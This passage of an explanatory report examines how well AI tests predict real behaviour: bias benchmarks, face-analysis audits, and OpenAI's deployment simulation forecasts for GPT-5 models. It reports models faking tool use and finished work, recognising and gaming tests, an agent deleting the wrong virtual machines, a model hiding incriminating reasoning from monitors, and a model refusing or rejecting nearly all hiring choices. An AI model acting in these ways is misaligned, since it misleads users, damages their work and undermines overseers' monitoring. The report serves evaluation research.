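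The analyst can partly check the third assumption, but the data can't directly test the first two.

Ulichney and Coston tried the method on a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive-care units. They trained a model at hospital 208, whose patients were close to average in age and ethnicity, and used three other hospitals as the new sites. Hospital 443 had younger patients and more African Americans, hospital 199 had more white patients, and hospital 283 had older patients and more whose ethnicity was recorded as unknown or "other".

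The first experiment used real patient records but simulated the outcomes, so the true error was known. In the simulation, older patients were both more likely to have the outcome and less likely to be tested. The combined method, which corrects for both the mix of patients and who was tested, had the least bias at all three new hospitals. Correcting only for the mix of patients became more misleading as testing depended more strongly on age. Correcting only for who was tested worked at the original hospital but not at new ones.

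The combined method's advantage was smaller in total error, which includes random variation. Correcting only for the patient mix did about as well as the combined method at hospital 443, and correcting only for testing did about as well as it at hospital 199. The results at hospital 283 were too uncertain to rank the methods.

A second experiment used real laboratory results for four outcomes:

- a high level of BNP, a hormone that indicates strain on the heart;
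- a high level of troponin, a sign of heart damage;
- a high level of creatine kinase, a sign of muscle damage;
- a low level of oxygen in the blood.

The model's estimated error differed substantially between hospitals for BNP and low oxygen, but was more stable for the other two. For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at hospital 199, the combined method's error estimate was significantly larger than the one based on the original hospital's results. A buyer who relied on those results would have expected the model to do better. Nobody can confirm which estimate was right, because there are no results for the untested patients.

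In further simulations where the assumptions fail, the combined method and the simpler ones all become biased if an unrecorded factor affects both the decision to test and the outcome. This could realistically happen in intensive care, where a doctor may order a heart test because of a symptom missing from the analyst's data. All the methods also become biased when patients with the same characteristics have different risks at the two hospitals. In that case, the new hospital needs outcomes from its own patients to find the error.

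## Do bias tests of language models match what the models do in realistic use?

Few studies have compared short bias tests of language models with the same models' behavior in longer tasks. Those studies found that the tests predicted behavior in the longer tasks poorly. A model can answer every question in a standard bias test neutrally and still treat applicants differently by race or sex when it screens their résumés.

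### How the tests work

Analysts at the hospital could compare predictions with outcomes because each patient either returned or didn't. A bedtime story or a hiring recommendation usually has no such outcome, so testers look for differences between groups in the model's responses that nothing in the request justifies.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, contains multiple-choice questions about people in situations that give too little information for an answer. One such question might be whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, and the unbiased answer is "unknown".

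WinoBias tests pronouns, with sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model has to work out whom "he" refers to, and testers then replace "he" with "she". Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, turn the difference into a score:

stereotype score = average of (probability of the right answer in the stereotypical version − probability of the right answer in the other version).

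If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 90% for "he" and 70% for "she", the sentence contributes 0.2.

In a paired-prompt test, testers submit the same request twice and change only a name that suggests the person's race or sex. For yes/no decisions on n pairs,

gap = (b − c)/n,

where b is the number of pairs in which only the first group's candidate gets a yes, and c is the number in which only the second group's candidate does.

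### Short tests against longer tasks

Lum and colleagues checked whether the bias measured by short tests matches the bias in longer texts. They gave three short tests and three writing tasks to seven chat models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM). The writing tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a profile of a product's user, and a reading exercise for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 jobs, and the researchers counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

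The middle-sized Llama 2 model had the least bias on all three short tests. On the three writing tasks, each scored in three ways, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons. A model picked at random from the three sizes would average three. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Seven models are too few to tell a useless test from a slightly useful one, but a good test should have predicted the writing results much better. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a developer who tested a model on bedtime stories instead of the benchmarks would still learn little about its bias in reading exercises.

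Newer models answer some of the best-known benchmarks neutrally almost every time. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten tests of job-related gender bias to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every model scored within 0.01 of zero on BBQ, one of these benchmarks. Anthropic still included BBQ in its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

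Other tests of the same ten models did find bias, but in opposite directions. In the table, a positive score means the answers favoured men or followed a stereotype, and a negative score means they favoured women.

| Test | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rate opinions about the workplace | +0.19 |
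| Hiring probe | Choose between two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

Three other tests had averages close to zero. Guey and colleagues count these as detecting bias too, because the average size of the models' scores, ignoring direction, was clearly above zero. But chance alone pushes an average of absolute values above zero, as it does with expected calibration error. The five results in the table are more convincing because their direction hardly ever changed when the researchers resampled the questions.

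The tests also ranked the models differently by bias. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.07 across eight tests, while random rankings would average 0.12. Mistral Large had the highest WinoBias score, 0.83, but scored zero on the hiring probe. Qwen3-235B scored 0.18 on WinoBias and −0.83 on hiring. Across the nine models that answered both tests, the absolute values of the two scores had a correlation of about −0.6, though nine models are too few to rule out chance. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4, refused to choose between candidates at all.

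Part of the disagreement is noise, because each test had only 12 to 40 questions. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking such similar models reliably would take about 250 questions for Marked Personas and 1,000 for BiasLab. When they added six older or smaller models, which differed more in ability, several tests became more consistent. But the tests still ranked the models differently, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

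### Adding realistic detail to a hiring test

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that a model can pass a simple hiring test for bias and fail a more realistic version. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with changed names and four different instructions not to discriminate. In the simple version, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about two percentage points or less in four openly available models.

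The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap caused by the added context favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

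Asking these three models to reason briefly before deciding eliminated the gap. The gap returned when the instructions also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 in this test because Claude 4 rejected nearly everyone. Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

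These swings may occur because a small preference changes a decision only when the candidate is close to the cut-off. Suppose a model scores candidates from 0 to 100 and adds one point for a woman's name. If the cut-off is 50 and everybody scores above 80, men and women have the same interview rate. If the cut-off rises to a level that 8% of men miss by less than a point, the women's rate is eight percentage points higher. If the model must choose between a man and a woman with identical résumés, it chooses the woman every time.

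Karvonen and Marks didn't test this explanation, but results from another field fit it. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) describes 19,800 decisions by 11 models about the urgency of emergency calls. In six of the 15 pairs of scenarios, all about violence in progress, changing a person's race, sex or religious appearance made almost no difference for any model. All the measurable bias came from the nine more ambiguous pairs. The direction of that bias depended on the language of the call.

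A test's wording also affects its results. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that measured bias changes systematically with how a question frames a choice. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tests 13 models on a stereotype benchmark, varying the year and audience stated in the prompt. All the models gave more stereotyped answers when the prompt mentioned 1990 than when it mentioned 2030. Changing the audience barely affected some models but moved others' scores by 13 percentage points.

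Karvonen and Marks's more realistic version is still a simulation, without detailed job descriptions or a human recruiter. It shows that a model can pass a bias test because the test leaves out ordinary details, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be at a real employer.

### Why a flagged bias may disappear

Biases in past economic forecasts often faded or changed direction, and so have some biases in AI systems. In the AI cases, the developer may have repaired the system or replaced it with a new model that happens to behave differently. A later test may also have differed from the original one, or the original result may have been due to chance. Of these explanations, only a repair would show that the check led to an improvement.

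A different test can make most biases seem to disappear without any change to the model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) uses "bias" more broadly to mean a tendency to keep giving one answer when many are equally valid, such as always naming the monarch when someone asks for a random popular butterfly. When asked directly, four models showed such a tendency on between 36% and 78% of 4,442 groups of opinion questions. Only about a quarter of these tendencies persisted when the questions were reworded. Further training reduced the frequency of the persistent ones by only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 points for the others.

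A bias can also remain inside a model that no longer shows it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how openly available models represent a user's expertise internally. The user's race, sex and social class affected this representation even when the models' answers showed no difference between groups. When the researchers altered the representation directly, the answers changed, so the remaining association could affect answers too. But the intervention was artificial, and the association may have no effect in ordinary use.

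Checking a model's internals is therefore useful, but the results may not carry over to realistic text either. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that detectors of internal bias had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on paired test sentences, but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

### Hiring bias across model generations

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the same hiring test to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They used about 6,000 real US job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Each model answered yes or no when asked whether to call each candidate. They tested 13 of the models for gender bias in the same way, with twice as many pairs.

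The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose only the white candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. A field experiment at 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. The table shows the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|
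| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black candidates (seven after correcting for the number of tests), and none significantly favoured white candidates. In the gender test, ten of the 12 newer models favoured women.

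The newer models do behave differently. The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo was more than 13 standard errors from zero, too large to be chance, and all the models received the same prompt, so a change of test can't explain this reversal either. But only one model in the study dates from 2023, so we can't tell whether its bias was typical of that year.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against discrimination first overcorrected and then became more precise. This is plausible, and GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero gaps are consistent with it. But they didn't compare any model before and after such training, and model size may also affect the gaps. The small Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black candidates by 3.0 points, while the larger and slightly newer Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap.

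Whatever the cause, an employer who corrected for the gap found in 2023 could have increased bias. Adding 2.1 points to the call-back rate of Black candidates would have roughly removed GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the same adjustment would have widened the gap in favour of Black candidates from 1.0 to 3.2 points. Economists' corrections for past forecast bias sometimes failed in the same way.

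Most other hiring tests also show the new preference for women. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), David Rozado found that nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. But the size of the preference depends heavily on the test, from almost nothing in some of Gao and colleagues' results to 12 points in Karvonen and Marks's.

Even the direction of social class bias depends on the test. In Guey and colleagues' forced-choice test, models picked the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions. But in Facchini's test of investment decisions, every model preferred founders from elite universities.

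### Face analysis and a bias that companies repaired

The clearest case of a repair is in software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament. The products misclassified up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. After all three companies had released new versions, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and included two more companies.

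| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The test was the same, and the improvements were far too large to be due to chance. Amazon and Kairos, the two added companies, still had error rates about as high as those in the first audit, so it is unlikely that the whole industry had improved. This comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier. The companies in the first audit also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so their products may have improved less on other pictures. Still, the results are good evidence that publishing the bias led companies to reduce it.

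Face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, is a different task, and the evidence that bias has been fixed there is less direct. In 2019, NIST found that the accuracy of most algorithms differed between demographic groups. But some highly accurate identification algorithms already had no detectable group difference in false matches, according to a summary reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

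NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes the current tests, with results last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches three in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. It then compares false match rates across five regions, five age groups and both sexes, and reports the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest.

A ratio is useful here because the gap between groups can shrink when a system simply becomes more accurate. If error rates of 20% and 10% both halve, the gap falls from ten points to five, but one group's error rate is still twice the other's. NIST also tests software that estimates age, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and group differences were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. This may reflect deliberate repairs, better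 models in general, or both.

Improving a face recognition algorithm doesn't help people whose photographs are still processed by an old version. A NIST presentation shows large gains in one company's face recognition between 2017 and 2026, but lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. Poor lighting or a badly placed camera can also make a system fail to recognize members of some groups more often, whereas NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits.

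The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Regulators found more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. By March 2026, there were also at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. We can't calculate an error rate from these arrests without knowing how many searches the police made.

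### Provocative prompts and real conversations

Developers can also measure bias in a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) does. The company first wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The models were close to neutral on calm questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

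OpenAI then applied the same method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. This production rate, the frequency of a behaviour in a released model's real traffic, is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 1% of those. The two results therefore measure different things and don't contradict each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, a 2026 update to the model's safety report, similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent average traffic.

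The 30% improvement came on the same test, so it reflects a change in the models. OpenAI built the test to guide training as well as to measure progress, so training could well have reduced the bias, but the improvement may be smaller on questions outside the test. The grader was a version of GPT-5, one of the models under evaluation, which could have affected the comparison.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), an earlier study of real requests, found more bias in longer tasks, as Lum and colleagues' work would suggest. Researchers varied the user's name and had a grading model look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between responses. The grading model found them in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some subject areas with older models. The request "Write a story" produced stereotypes more often than any other prompt tested. The grading model agreed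 with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the low estimates for racial stereotypes are less certain.

For political bias, the choice of grader can change the result. Anthropic tests models with pairs of prompts that take opposite political sides, but admits that political bias has no agreed definition, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports. The scores in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* range from 66% even-handed for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 89%. When Anthropic used GPT-5 instead of Claude as the grader for 250 of the prompts, Llama 4's result changed the most. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one of the two responses hadn't done what the user asked.

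Users may judge the same models more harshly than developers do. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. The participants judged only political answers, while OpenAI's estimate covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, so a slant that was obvious to participants could still be very rare in that estimate.

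## How well have pre-release tests predicted the misbehaviour of deployed chat models?

A developer can check how informative a pre-release test was by using its result to forecast misbehaviour, then counting that misbehaviour once the model is in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes. But for the one model with blind forecasts, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

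### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. They take conversations that users had with the current model, pick user messages at random and delete everything after them. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An AI grader labels each reply, and the share showing a given misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. After release, the same grader labels real replies so the researchers can compare the two rates.

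The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each forecast requires an earlier model's conversations, so the four releases provide three sets of forecasts, each covering 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are kinds of deception, such as inventing web search results.

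All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore cover only part of the traffic, and people who opt out may ask for different things.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the team worked out those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. It registered a first version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts couldn't have been fitted to the outcomes, but the team made them after the model was in use.

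### Did misbehaviour rise or fall as forecast?

OpenAI already tested its models on difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three model changes give 27 cases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the rate in production would rise or fall.

| Change in production rate | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
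|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation did better only for rates that changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which rates those will be. Four of the 13 large changes come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. Across all 20 categories, including those without a set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes.

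Three of the six wrong predictions from difficult prompts concern extremist content. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change. In use, the rate of unsafe answers went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The early rates are based on a handful of conversations, but the last is based on about 30. Excluding extremism, the simulation correctly predicted nine of ten large changes and the difficult prompts seven, a much smaller difference than when extremism is included.

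A model could also score perfectly on difficult prompts but improve little in production. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 to none, but the rate of such answers in production fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

### The forecast of no change

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

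Much of this accuracy arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates from the simulation have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast instead gives a correlation of 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both forecasts. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

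| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as the simulation forecast. The no-change forecast was about three times too low for calculator hacking, and it wasn't wrong by much more than a factor of five in any category.

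Williams and colleagues had registered a formal comparison in advance. For a forecast rate p, and K cases of the misbehaviour among N replies, the penalty is

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]/N.

A forecaster minimizes this loss, on average, by stating the true rate. The same proportional error adds more loss when the behaviour is more common. Forecasting half the true rate adds about 100 times as much loss for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times.

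The next table shows how many categories the simulation won against each rival, with a one-sided p-value for the average difference in loss.

| Version of the GPT-5.4 comparison | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April forecasts, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
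| After corrections, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The corrections fixed two mistakes in the rival forecasts, both of which had made the simulation look better. One was in the calculation for difficult prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Because the team found the mistakes after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't treat the final result against difficult prompts as confirmation, even though the p-value is below 0.05.

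The final comparison with the no-change forecast depends heavily on one category. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower total loss.

The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group.

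### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. After the release, the researchers could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If A is its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, B its simulated rate on its own conversations and C its actual rate, then

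A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

The first factor on the right measures the change in traffic, and the second measures the flaws in the simulation. For example, if A is 12, B is 10 and C is 20, the change in traffic multiplies the forecast by 1.2 and the flaws in the simulation multiply it by 0.5. The two errors partly cancel, and the forecast is 0.6 of the true rate.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had copied the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed the problem.

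Some of these flaws affected successive models similarly. The simulated harassment rate was too low by a factor of 1.5 for GPT-5.2 (37.6 per 100,000, against an actual rate of 56.0) and 1.7 for GPT-5.4 (36.5 against 63.4). Comparing one simulation with another removes their shared error, which helps to explain why the method predicted the direction of a change better than it predicted rates.

The small effect of traffic is encouraging, but all four models belong to one series and people used them in much the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work as well for a model with very different abilities or tools. Old conversations would contain few of the requests that such a model would attract.

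### Rates that moved without a new model

For the typical category of misbehaviour, the production rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories whose rates changed most. This comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data cover only two weeks.

OpenAI revised its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so some of the movement in the rates could reflect real changes in behaviour, but some must be noise. If GPT-5's 200,000 conversations were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, a misbehaviour that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 1.4 times a week, and its weekly rate would often double or drop to zero by chance.

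The researchers scored the GPT-5.4 forecasts on a single fortnight, starting a week after release. A forecast that matched that fortnight could have been wrong two months later. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, rather than drawing from a longer period as they did. That would make the replayed traffic more current, but it wouldn't account for changes OpenAI makes to the product later.

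### Tests that a model can recognize

Pre-release tests can also give unrepresentative results because they look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts of its own behaviour came from a test. The transcripts came from ordinary use, the simulation and several standard tests. They also used an AI monitor to look for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

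| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

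Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 27% of transcripts from the scheming tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated, compared with 0.02% of real conversations. Nearly all of the mentions in the scheming tests came from one test about sabotaging safety work, which supplied more than half of the test transcripts. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the reasoning never mentioned being evaluated.

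A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. But this can't easily explain why difficult prompts predicted production rates poorly, because those prompts also came from real conversations. They more likely predicted poorly because they were selected from situations where earlier models failed, and a new model may fail in others.

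### New kinds of misbehaviour

Tests for known problems can't reveal ones that nobody has thought of, so Williams and colleagues had an AI auditor search the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. This search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT traffic during the study, so the search has succeeded once, on a fairly common problem.

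The auditor found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers conclude that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about three in 100,000 replies, assuming the auditor would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. The method mostly can't detect rarer problems, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

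### Coding agents and later releases

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. So in a separate experiment with about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees, another language model generated the tools' responses. That model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

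A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated ending for the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge for eight rounds, so other judges may identify the real ending more often. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge, and it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

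Forecasts for newer models have been hard to check because OpenAI kept changing its methods. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, called the simulation experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the simulation had changed too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the actual rates.

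OpenAI's harassment measurements had changed considerably. In April, it forecast about 56 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it detected no significant difference in harassment between the two models in its new simulation.

The new simulation seems closer to real use. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour. These figures measure only flaws in the simulation and exclude any change in traffic after the next release. OpenAI also tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the changes it reported could be false alarms.

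A later forecast had some support. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside OpenAI, would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, and monitoring of real internal work found an increase of similar size. In one case, the agent couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it deleted work on three others. This check was less independent than the GPT-5.4 study because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

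OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by the next model, Astra, as by GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors had relied on to detect misbehaviour by coding agents, so the actual improvement may be smaller.

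### Repeating the forecasts with public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so the researchers tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

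*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but it would rarely be enough to tell whether a new model misbehaves twice as often as the last.

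Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. These six, which include fabricated facts, calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, often involve tools or longer tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so they contain few of the situations in which these problems arise.

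Outside auditors also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognize deception. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour in the three-model study rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know that the model was less sure than it sounded.

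They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, for the 11 models that both covered. The two rankings agreed more closely than the tests of gender bias that Guey and colleagues compared. But nobody compared the rankings with misbehaviour rates in production at the other developers, so both methods could still be wrong about behaviour in use.

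### The graders and the search for independent evidence

All the production rates in OpenAI's study come from an AI grader. If the grader misses half of all cases, the forecast and the production rate will both be halved, and the forecast will look just as accurate. Agreement between the two therefore can't show that either is right. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that more capable graders' severity ratings were closer to those of human experts, which suggests that this weakness may shrink as graders improve.

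Some failures become visible only after the reply that the grader reads. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The model's code deleted entire rows, and the problem became clear when the user complained. The simulation stops before the user can answer, and the graders in the forecasting study labelled only the model's last reply even in real conversations, so the failure rates for both simulated and real conversations could miss such a case.

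Every forecast described so far comes from OpenAI, which built the models, the simulation and the graders. A true replication would need conversations and misbehaviour rates from another developer's deployed models. The nearest outside study is *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), from the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and the company that makes its simulation software. It tested four versions of a customer-service agent with invented customers instead of replayed conversations, and measured service failures such as mishandling a request for a new card.

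The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. Failure scores in simulation and real use correlated at 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulation, in which a language model played the customer without a detailed plan, ranked the version that did best in real use as the worst.

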